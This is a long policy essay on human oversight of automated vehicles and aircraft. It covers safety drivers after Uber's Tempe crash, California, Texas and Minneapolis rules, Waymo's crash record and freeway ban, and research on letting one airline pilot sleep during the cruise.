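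Vasquez would have had a few seconds to respond if she had been looking at the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but she did not need to. That makes her a poor example of what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

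Still, the overall result seems unfair. Vasquez was responsible for her own attention, but Uber's managers decided to remove her colleague, leave the footage unwatched and switch off the brakes that might have saved Herzberg. Punishing a safety driver also gives a company little reason to make those decisions differently. Arizona's governor did suspend Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash.

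### California's rules for test drivers

California now requires companies to use safety drivers before they test cars without anyone in the driver's seat. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current regulations on 28 April 2026, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises their three stages. A company first tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, and can then apply to operate commercially. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, so a company must complete a million test miles before it can use heavy trucks commercially. According to the trade press article *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (CCJ), it may drive up to 400,000 of these miles outside California.

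This gives the safety driver a clear purpose and a way for the requirement to end. The driver protects the public while the company gathers evidence that the car can do without one. But mileage alone is weak evidence. Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. That is about eleven times California's minimum for a light vehicle, yet the software still could not handle a pedestrian crossing between junctions.

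In addition to mileage, California requires companies to submit a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case is likely to matter more than the mileage, because reviewers can ask how the software would treat a person crossing outside a crosswalk, even if the car has not yet encountered such a person.

California DMV's *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft of the regulations, sets out the detailed requirements for drivers. According to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, this was the second set of changes published for comment, after one in December. Under the draft, a test driver must sit in the driver's seat, understand the limits of the technology, be able to take physical control immediately, and have "situational awareness" of the automated system and the vehicle's surroundings.

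To qualify, a driver must have held a valid licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point on their record. They must not have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years disqualifies them, as does a licence suspension for it. The employer must enrol the driver in a state programme that monitors driving records, and must immediately remove anyone who stops meeting the conditions.

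The company must also train its drivers. An experienced driver must teach them behind the wheel what the system can and cannot do, and they must practise recovering from dangerous situations. The amount of instruction must reflect each driver's experience with the technology and how mature the technology is.

These conditions are sensible, but most would not have addressed what went wrong in Tempe. Uber's training already included lessons on the system's limits and closed-course practice with motorised pedestrian dummies. Vasquez had two speeding citations in the three years before she joined, so California's limit on violation points might have excluded her, but only by luck, because a speeding record doesn't show whether someone will look at a phone.

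The Tempe driver lacked situational awareness, but the draft's sections on test drivers do not require a second person or a camera that detects when the driver looks away. They require drug and alcohol testing programmes only for drivers of heavy vehicles. A company might include such measures in its safety case, and a careful regulator could insist on them. Otherwise, California may learn only after a crash that a driver was not paying attention, as Arizona did.

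### Tesla's monitors change seats

Tesla began offering paid robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat whom it called a safety monitor. Texas has allowed automated vehicles to operate without a person aboard since 2017, so Tesla was not using monitors to meet a legal requirement for a fit human to be present.

A monitor in the passenger seat can watch the road, help riders and tell the car to stop. But they have no pedals and can steer only by reaching across to the wheel. Stopping would have been the right response in Tempe, but it is wrong if the car has pulled out in front of faster traffic and needs to accelerate. Even a monitor who is as alert as a driver may therefore be unable to prevent some accidents.

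California's draft would not have allowed this arrangement in its first testing stage, which requires the test driver to be in the driver's seat. Tesla would first have had to qualify for driverless testing. The draft also bars companies from charging passengers during testing.

In September 2025 Tesla moved its monitors into the driver's seat for trips that included motorways. This gave them the wheel and pedals, as Vasquez had. It also made their effectiveness depend on attention, as hers did, because a safety driver at motorway speed has very little time to correct a mistake.

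Tesla presented the change as a precaution for faster roads, but critics pointed out that a new state law, SB 2807, took effect on 1 September. It requires companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before they operate automated vehicles commercially without a human driver. The department can suspend or withdraw that authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. A person in the driver's seat could keep a car outside the law's scope, but a person in the passenger seat probably could not.

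Precaution explains the move better than the new law does. Monitors stayed in the passenger seat on ordinary city trips, which would make little sense if Tesla had moved them to avoid the law. The authorisation requirement also did not apply until 2026, after the department had written its detailed rules. Tesla may still have wanted to look cautious while officials were drafting the rules, so the law could have influenced the timing without forcing the change.

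SB 2807 requires a company to state that its vehicles can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the automation fails, among other conditions. Unlike California's regulations, it does not require the company to complete a set number of miles with a safety driver. This avoids relying on a bored person in the driver's seat, but it relies more on the company's own account of its technology.

Tesla gave its first public rides without a monitor in the car in January 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, said the company was starting with a few such cars in a larger fleet that still carried monitors. Observers reported that other Teslas were following some of the cars without monitors.

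Someone in a following car can help stranded passengers or report bad driving. But the robotaxi may block their view of a pedestrian stepping out in front of it, and they cannot reach its brakes. Unless they have a remote control link, they can do less to prevent a crash than a monitor in the passenger seat. Even with a link, they would have to notice the danger from further away and send a command to the car in time.

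## Laws that would put a person back into driverless taxis and trucks

Tesla voluntarily put human monitors in its robotaxis and began removing them in January 2026. Later that year, Minneapolis council members tried to require one in every robotaxi in the city, although no company was carrying paying passengers there yet. The rule would have applied even to companies whose cars had driven millions of miles elsewhere without a human driver.

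### The Minneapolis ordinance

The councillors were mainly worried about Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 driverless cars across 15 US cities. Waymo began testing in Minneapolis and neighbouring St Paul in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, each with a person in the driver's seat.

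Under the ordinance, every robotaxi would carry a "safety monitor", a licensed driver with "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration". The company would have to pay the monitor at least the minimum wage. The rule would have taken effect in October 2027.

The council approved the ordinance on 1 October 2026, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. Supporters tried to override the veto on 15 October but won only seven of the nine votes needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). The ordinance is not law, though Robin Wonsley, one of its leading supporters, promised to try again.

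Frey wanted the state to regulate robotaxis instead. His spokesperson called the city's rules "a back door ban" and warned that they would tempt the state to override the city, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026). The warning about an override was realistic. It is unclear whether Minnesota cities have the power to make such rules, and state legislators had already considered a bill that, in some versions, would have barred cities from imposing their own permits, fees or restrictions on autonomous vehicles, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Minneapolis Moves to Regulate Driverless Vehicles Before Waymo Arrives* (2026). That bill failed, so Minnesota still has no law specifically about driverless cars.

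### What the proposals demand of the person

Under the Minneapolis wording, Tesla's first monitors in Austin would not have qualified because they sat in the passenger seat. A company also could not comply using a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, such as the one Zoox has built.

The ordinance's wording is much weaker on fitness. News reports mention a driver's licence but no training, limit on hours or alcohol test. Minnesota's drink-driving law covers anyone in "physical control" of a vehicle, so a drunk monitor would probably be committing an offence anyway, but that law doesn't address a sober monitor who is half asleep.

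A Minnesota House bill that would also have required a human operator came closer to requiring that the operator be fit. Its permit text calls for a "human safety operator" who is physically present and has "the ability at all times to monitor" the vehicle and intervene. A person asleep in the driver's seat has immediate access to the controls but cannot monitor the vehicle. But the phrase does not provide a test that an inspector could apply before a shift. The bill stalled in a House committee in March, according to KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026).

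In 2025, Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles in the city, and a Massachusetts bill, H3669, would apply the requirement more widely. The state already requires a licensed driver on board during testing, so these proposals would mainly keep that person there after testing ended.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, tabulates state laws in *Highly automated vehicles* (2026). In July 2026 only Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Vermont always required a licensed driver on board, and their laws covered only testing. Arkansas required one for the first six months of a company's operations. Kansas required one for the first twelve months, except in vehicles that have no manual controls or are not meant to carry people. Fourteen states, including Minnesota, had no specific law. About half the states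 allowed companies to run at least some Level 4 vehicles without a licensed person inside.

California's legislature passed AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024, which would each have required a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Newsom vetoed both, arguing in his first veto that the DMV already had enough authority to regulate the trucks. The DMV's April 2026 rules then allowed companies to operate heavy driverless trucks in the state once they had completed the required test miles. The vetoed bills would have required a safety operator even after testing.

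A law requiring a person in driverless trucks would subject that person to more fitness requirements than a similar law for taxis, even if the truck law mentioned only a licence. Federal rules already require drivers of heavy commercial trucks to pass medical examinations, take drug and alcohol tests and limit their hours. Those rules would probably cover a person who sat at the wheel ready to take over. A robotaxi monitor with an ordinary car licence does not have to meet any of them.

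### Jobs and the charge of a ban

Supporters in Minneapolis were open about wanting to protect jobs. In MPR News' *Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions as Waymo test-driving continues* (2026), Said Mohamed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, said that many drivers had put their whole lives into the industry. Councillor Jamal Osman argued that drivers spend their earnings in the city, while money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley". Drivers had recently won minimum pay standards in Minnesota, which would do little for them if companies no longer needed drivers.

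Councillors also raised concerns about safety and disruption. Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses in other cities and blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in 2025. Firefighters in San Francisco had complained in 2023 that driverless cars were obstructing emergency vehicles. A person on board could also help a passenger who falls ill or needs assistance with a wheelchair.

Waymo called the proposal "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles". The company and its supporters said driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers and give people who cannot drive another way to travel. Some disabled passengers may prefer a car with no driver, because drivers have discriminated against people with service animals. A monitor could help these passengers but might also treat them badly.

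Calling the rule a ban is largely fair in economic terms. A company would have to pay for the sensors and computers as well as a person in every car, so its rides would probably cost more to provide than an ordinary taxi's. Tesla did carry paying passengers with monitors on board, but it treated the monitors as a temporary expense. If Waymo stayed away, the ordinance would protect rideshare drivers' jobs, as its supporters wanted, but nobody would be hired as a monitor.

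If the rule keeps robotaxis out, the city should compare their safety with that of the human drivers who would carry the passengers instead. If Waymo comes and hires monitors, the useful comparison is between robotaxis with and without a monitor.

### Waymo's crash record

Researchers have mostly compared driverless cars with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the newest peer-reviewed study that Waymo lists, compared the company's record over 56.7 million driverless miles with police crash data from the same areas. Among eleven crash types, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

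Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same methods. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars were in 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

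*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger 2026), an independent study done for IIHS, supports the general finding. It used companies' reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 but counted only those a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because companies must report scrapes that ordinary drivers would ignore. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

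These comparisons have limits that matter in Minneapolis. They exclude freeways, and Waymo's figures come from cities without much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how the software compares with a fit driver. Rideshare drivers may well be safer than the average motorist, but Waymo says no public data exist to test this. Its injury figures also depend on an estimate that police records miss 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers.

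Even so, the reductions are too large for these limits to explain easily, at least on city streets in good weather. If the ordinance kept Waymo out of Minneapolis, it would more likely increase deaths than reduce them, though the effect of snow is the main uncertainty.

The figures cannot show whether a monitor would make a Waymo even safer. Waymo publishes its mileage only for cars with nobody in the driver's seat, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for supervised cars to compare with the rate for driverless ones. A low crash rate leaves fewer crashes for a monitor to prevent, but a monitor might still prevent some of them.

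### Why California took Waymo off its freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides and in June filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo later resumed the rides.

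On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026) that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the vehicles had repeatedly entered places where people were working. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

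The DMV's concern stands despite the low crash rates, because Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways and a car that drives past workers without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash. The department was right to treat the earlier incursions as a warning, especially since the fixes made after May had not worked. The order will stay in effect until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

### Which failures a monitor could prevent

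A person at the controls would have had very different amounts of time to act in the failures that critics cite. This table gives rough estimates of those times for someone who was already watching.

| Failure | Time to act | What the person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars block streets during a power cut | Minutes | Drive them out of the way |
| Waymo cars enter closed freeway work zones | Several seconds | Brake or steer away on seeing the signs and cones |
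| Waymo car tries to pass a police traffic break | Several seconds | Slow down behind the patrol cars |
| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses | A few seconds | Brake on realising that the car will not |
| Cruise car hits a pedestrian whom another vehicle has thrown into its path, then drags her (2023) | Almost none before the impact; a few seconds after it | Keep the car still after the impact |
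| Another vehicle runs into a stationary Waymo | Almost none | Usually nothing |

The best argument for having a person on board is that they can move a car that stops and blocks a street, for example when an ambulance needs to pass. This takes little vigilance, because even a bored employee would notice that the car had stopped. A company could instead send staff or use remote assistance, but a power cut across a city may strand many cars at once, when both kinds of help are hardest to get.

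Near work zones and school buses, the person needs to be watching already. A monitor who has seen a Waymo stop correctly for hundreds of school buses will expect it to stop for the next one, and may realise too late that it isn't slowing down. Mackworth's participants had the same problem with the clock, but the monitor might wait months between errors. A mandate that requires only a licence does little to ensure the person is still paying attention by then.

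In the Cruise case, an on-board driver probably could not have avoided the pedestrian, but would very likely have known that someone was under the car and left it where it was. A monitor can therefore reduce the harm from some crashes they could not have prevented.

In most of Waymo's recorded crashes, a monitor would have had little to do. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, and it was stationary in 28. They judged that it was the main contributor in five and possibly in another five, which amounts to at most one such crash every five million miles. At that rate, a monitor who covered 50,000 miles a year would encounter one about once a century.

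*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern across all the companies that report to the federal regulator. In same-direction sideswipes, the driverless car was stationary in about 65 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for human-driven vehicles. In rear-end crashes serious enough to be counted, the driverless car rarely ran into the other vehicle.

Both studies depend on reports that the companies wrote. When Jang used a language model to identify which vehicle had struck the other, the model tended to follow the company's account. It identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues had to judge blame from the written accounts, so their figure of 54 out of 64 may be too favourable to Waymo. Some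 stationary cars may also have stopped where they should not have, in which case a monitor could have moved them before anyone hit them.

A monitor would therefore help most with stranded cars and with mistakes that develop over several seconds, such as entering a work zone. California's order addresses those mistakes by stopping driverless travel only on the roads where they occurred. Waymo says it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A person is therefore back in the car where the software is known to be unreliable, and can leave once Waymo has fixed it.

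Minneapolis could do something similar for snow by requiring trained monitors through a company's first winter and then reviewing how often they had to intervene. That would protect passengers until the city has evidence of how the vehicles handle snow, but it would not save rideshare drivers' jobs for long.

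## Why airliners still need two pilots

An airliner spends most of its journey on autopilot, yet the law requires two pilots. European Union rules require two at the controls of any commercial jet, and of any other commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. US rules require at least two for airline flights in large aircraft. Some smaller aeroplanes may fly with one, partly because a crash would kill fewer people, according to *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a study of single-pilot flying.

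Aircraft manufacturers would like Europe to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on the idea, and that research finished in June 2025. The researchers had to work out what the second pilot contributes and whether anything else could provide it.

### Licences, medicals and alcohol limits

Airline pilots must prove their fitness far more often than safety drivers do. In the US they need an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, and their employers must check their skills regularly. Captains must pass a medical examination every year, or every six months once they turn 40.

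US rules forbid pilots to fly within eight hours of drinking alcohol, while under its influence, or with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.04 percent or more, which is half of California's limit for ordinary drivers. A pilot who drank heavily could still be above the 0.04 percent limit after waiting eight hours. Airlines must also give random alcohol tests to staff in safety-critical jobs. In recent years the minimum has been one test a year for every ten such employees, so a pilot could easily go several years without one.

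All these checks happen at intervals. A pilot may fall ill a week after a medical, or arrive for work sober but exhausted. During the flight, only the other pilot can keep checking that their colleague is fit to fly.

### How often pilots become unfit in the air

Incapacitation can be total, as in a seizure, or partial, when a pilot can still do some tasks. It can also be obvious or subtle. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours, or about one every two million hours. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck give a tenth of that rate from the same source, apparently by mistake. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) puts the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation at around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. It doesn't state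 the period, but this probably means per flight hour.

Medical examinations cannot predict more than half of pilot incapacitations, according to Zon and Roelen. Doctors can check for heart disease, but they cannot foresee illnesses such as food poisoning. In a 1991 survey of airline pilots that Roelen and colleagues describe, stomach and bowel problems caused 58 percent of incapacitations and blocked ears another 14 percent.

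Subtle incapacitation seems to be much more common. The roughly 6,300 European pilots who gave usable answers to the project's survey reported noticing it in a colleague, on average, about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, which is several thousand times the medical rate. The survey did not define the term, and many pilots counted fatigue, so the two figures measure different things. Pilots who had noticed it may also have been more likely to respond. Even if the true rate were a tenth as high, a pilot would still be far more likely to fly with a drowsy colleague than an unconscious one.

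Roelen and van Droogenbroeck report that, in American accident records from 1980 to 1989, pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, and all the deaths occurred on flights with one pilot. The charter aircraft had much less automation than a modern airliner, so these figures overstate the danger of having only one pilot in an airliner today.

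Regulators rely on the second pilot when they decide how healthy a pilot must be. Under the "1% rule", they can accept a pilot with up to a 1 percent chance of incapacitation in a year. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the chance in any one hour is about one in a million. Only about a tenth of flying time is so close to take-off or landing that a collapse is immediately dangerous. The rule then assumes that the other pilot fails to take over safely in one of every hundred such cases. Multiplying these figures gives about one fatal accident per billion flight hours:

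1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The calculation leaves out the cruise because the other pilot has plenty of time to take over then. If that pilot is asleep, the calculation must also include the chance that nobody wakes them in time. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue that the manufacturers' proposal would require a new way of assessing medical risk, because the present one treats a two-pilot cockpit as a main safeguard.

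### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit for a short break. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain tried to get back in but could not. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Lubitz had a valid licence and medical certificate. The authorities knew about an earlier episode of depression, which was noted on his certificate, but not that he had become ill again and was seeing several doctors, one of whom had recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital two weeks before the crash. He hid sick notes from his employer. French investigators thought he was probably afraid of losing his right to fly, and they found that German doctors lacked clear guidance on when to break a patient's confidence.

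The medical system therefore depended on a pilot reporting an illness that could end his career. After the crash, the EU required airlines to assess pilots' psychological fitness before employing them to fly, and to give them access to a support programme. Support may persuade some pilots to ask for help, but an assessment at hiring cannot detect an illness that begins years later.

EASA responded within days by recommending that at least two authorised people stay in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would usually take the empty place. US airlines already did this. An attendant cannot fly the aircraft but could open the door, and Lubitz might not have acted with someone watching.

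In 2016 EASA relaxed its recommendation and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. They argued that it made the cockpit door open more often and more predictably, which could help a hijacker. This concern is reasonable, but dropping the practice leaves a pilot alone for several minutes on an ordinary flight. The manufacturers' proposal would extend that to more than two hours.

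### The plan to let one pilot sleep

Under the proposal, formally called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would handle take-off, climb, descent and landing. During the cruise they would take turns to rest for up to two and a half hours, with the autopilot on throughout. They could begin a rest only if the aircraft had no serious faults and they expected no difficult weather. If something went wrong, the pilot flying would wake the other.

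Crews already do something similar on a smaller scale. European guidance allows "controlled rest", in which a tired pilot naps in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then waits another 20 before taking control. Very long flights carry a third or fourth pilot so that pilots can take turns sleeping while two stay on duty. The new arrangement would let some of those flights operate with only two pilots.

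The 20-minute wait allows for sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking. Zon and Roelen say it can last up to 35 minutes. Some emergencies leave much less time. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness without oxygen. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time. If they failed, and the pilot flying also had trouble, the aircraft would have no conscious pilot. Manufacturers are expected to make the aircraft begin an emergency descent automatically.

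The pilot flying also cannot leave to use the toilet while the other rests. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, so many would struggle to last through a full rest period. The resting pilot would then have to wake early and might have to take control while still groggy.

### An engine fire soon after waking

In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested how well crews cope when one pilot has just woken. Five two-pilot crews came to an A320 simulator in Germany at three in the morning, after sleeping 3.6 hours on average. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the other cockpit seat, and electrodes on the first officer's face recorded how deeply he slept.

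Two crews completed the full two and a half hours. For the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The first two crews faced the same fire about 40 minutes after their rest period ended. This table shows the average time in minutes from the start of the fire to each step.

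| Step | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest interrupted (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the engine to idle | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Press the fire button | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Release the second extinguisher | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Clear the fire warning | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The crews were about equally fast at the urgent steps. The last step took longer after an interrupted rest, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but Fischer and colleagues say this step is not time-critical.

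This is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. Fischer and colleagues had planned for ten crews to fly both versions, but they recruited only five in ten months, so each crew flew once and statistical tests were impossible. They also measured mainly speed, and sleep inertia generally harms accuracy more. The first officers whose sleep they could record woke from light sleep, which tends to leave people less groggy than waking from deep sleep.

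One of the three woken first officers did not think he was fit to act. The captain did both jobs and checked his own work, which he said took more effort. The crew put out the fire, but it effectively had only one pilot during the emergency. We can't estimate from a single case how often this would happen in service, but it shows that a crew's times can look normal even when the second pilot contributes very little.

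Four of the five captains also reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One suggested that the person who had been awake might be the greater danger in an emergency. The captains started short of sleep and could not have coffee or food as they normally would, so the experiment may have exaggerated their fatigue. It also had no comparison flight in which both pilots stayed awake, so it is hard to tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone and how much from the long morning.

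Crews whose rest was interrupted said it was difficult to work as a team again. The sleeping pilot had missed more than an hour of the flight. One captain slowed down after the airport closed to give his colleague more time to wake up, and later wondered whether this kind of consideration could lead to unsafe decisions.

### Choosing an airport alone

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes a larger experiment on decision-making. Nine crews each flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator in Munich. This time the co-pilot flew while the captain was away. The captains waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar and did not sleep. To imitate recovery from sleep, they were supposed to watch for 15 minutes after returning, without acting or helping to make decisions.

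In the first scenario, a passenger on a flight to Buenos Aires became ill, seemed to improve and then needed urgent treatment. Lisbon was the obvious place to land, but strong winds closed its airport. In the second, a flight to San Francisco lost two hydraulic systems over the Atlantic, so it needed a longer runway. Niedermeier and Buch recorded what the pilots did and asked them to rate their workload and their awareness of the situation.

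The medical emergency was manageable for most co-pilots, whose median rating for mental demand while alone was 3 out of 10. The median for the hydraulic failures was 7.9, and two co-pilots gave the maximum rating. The captains rated their own awareness at least as highly as the co-pilots did, and most said the aircraft's displays helped them catch up quickly. That supports the manufacturers' view that good displays can replace some of what a pilot misses while resting. But the captains had been drinking coffee rather than sleeping, and they may have overrated their awareness because people don't always know when they lack information.

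One co-pilot, flying alone, missed the notice that Lisbon had closed and headed there. He discovered the mistake only when the captain led him through a structured review of their options, and they went to Faro instead. In the simulator, the mistake delayed them by a few minutes. In another crew, the captain returned to the cockpit and also chose Lisbon without noticing the closure. That crew ended up choosing Rabat. So being alone did not cause the oversight, but it delayed the conversation that might have exposed it.

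In eight of the 18 runs across both scenarios, the co-pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty. A second opinion later led the crews to change that choice in four of the eight. Not every change corrected a clear error, because some crews made different judgements about runway length.

After the hydraulic failures, one co-pilot waited for the captain's opinion and kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could take part, which moved the aircraft away from the airports in Britain. A pilot in this position must either decide alone or lose time, and the 15-minute rule makes the choice harder. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain broke the rule by working the controls or joining in decisions before the time was up. These captains had not really been asleep and knew they were alert, but captains woken by a real emergency may also be reluctant to sit and watch.

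### Could sensors replace a colleague?

If the only pilot awake collapses, something has to detect the collapse, wake the other pilot and keep the aircraft safe in the meantime. The autopilot can usually keep the aircraft safe during the cruise, but detecting the collapse is harder.

Zon and Roelen argue that a detection system should be as good as a human colleague. They put a colleague's average detection time at 90 seconds, based on a 1971 simulator study by Harper and colleagues in which pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated. Their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice. The available sensors did not convincingly meet even this modest standard, which is based on cockpits of half a century ago.

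Cameras can track a pilot's eyelids for signs of drowsiness, as they do in some cars, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. Measuring heart or brain activity could reveal more, though pilots are unlikely to accept wearing electrodes for hours or giving their employer so much medical data. Software could check for illogical commands, but a pilot may have no reason to give any command for long stretches of the cruise. The aircraft could prompt the pilot to press a button regularly, as some trains do, but a confused pilot might still press it.

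A second pilot can combine many weak signs that the other may be incapacitated, such as sweating, a change of skin colour or odd use of the controls, and then ask a question to find out what is wrong. Zon and Roelen found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation.

Manufacturers have suggested that cabin crew regularly check on a lone pilot. If they did so every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed would go undiscovered for seven and a half minutes on average. An attendant might also miss subtle confusion, and many cargo flights have no attendants. The visits could help keep a bored pilot awake, so they may be worth having alongside better sensors.

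This evidence has a large gap, because the experiments used existing cockpits. Manufacturers told the researchers that the new aircraft would monitor pilots and help them brief each other, but did not explain how the systems would work or how well. Zon and Roelen therefore concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate the same level of safety as with two pilots on duty. They did not show that a purpose-built aircraft would be less safe. The burden of proof belongs with the companies that want to change the rule, and they could have provided the missing information.

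### What manufacturers and pilots stand to gain

Manufacturers argue that automation has made aircraft more resilient and given pilots better support, so one person can manage a quiet cruise. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, accepted much of this reasoning but required safety at least equal to today's. It also called for specially certified aircraft, mental health screening for the pilots and protection against security threats. After Germanwings, that protection has to cover a resting pilot who is locked out of the cockpit.

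Planned sleep might make flying safer in one respect, because pilots already become drowsy on duty and one who has slept properly may be more alert for the landing. The A320 experiment gave mixed results. Of the two first officers who completed the rest period, one was noticeably less tired than his captain afterwards, while the other was no less tired.

Manufacturers also have a commercial interest, because an aircraft that needs fewer pilots on long routes would appeal to airlines. But Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit, assuming that limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same. The savings would come mainly from letting two pilots work flights that now need three or four. If an airline planned such a flight up to the new limit, it would depend on both pilots getting their sleep, and an interrupted rest might force the aircraft to land early. That risk would discourage a pilot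 from waking a colleague over a problem that might go away. Some pilots in the A350 experiment said they would have waited longer on a real flight for this reason.

Pilots' unions want at least two pilots on the flight deck throughout a flight. They argue that each pilot catches the other's mistakes and notices when the other is unwell, and the European research largely supports them. The unions also have jobs to protect, since fewer pilots per long flight would mean less work for their members. The American union ALPA hosts a paper in which Simons and colleagues object that sensors are unreliable and that existing long-haul research cannot be used to predict the effects of boredom and sleep inertia under the new system. Simons also worked on the European report on incapacitation, so the paper is not fully independent confirmation of that report.

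The dispute affected the research. Ferraiuolo (2025) records in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the project consulted Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and two international pilots' associations. The subject was so sensitive that the project cancelled its planned LinkedIn account and avoided conferences. Fischer and colleagues thought the politics might have made pilots less willing to volunteer. Those who took part had a personal stake in the result, which is a reason to give their recorded actions more weight than their opinions of the concept.

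EASA accepted the finding that smaller crews could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as two pilots in current cockpits. Its rulemaking now focuses on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots on duty, including systems that monitor whether pilots are alert or incapacitated. EASA will consider smaller crews only if those systems first prove useful on two-pilot flights.

This order is sensible because a colleague will be there if a sensor misses something, and airlines can compare what the sensor and the colleague each detected. It should produce plenty of evidence about drowsiness, but evidence about sudden collapse will come much more slowly. At 0.45 cases per million hours, ten million flight hours would produce only four or five cases, so regulators would still have to rely heavily on staged tests.

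## Supervising from a distance: delivery drones and robotaxi assistance

An airliner has two pilots, but drone delivery companies want one person on the ground to oversee many aircraft that mostly fly themselves. Robotaxi companies already use a similar arrangement for cars. The person may be thousands of miles away and may not be watching a particular machine when something goes wrong.

### One pilot for each drone

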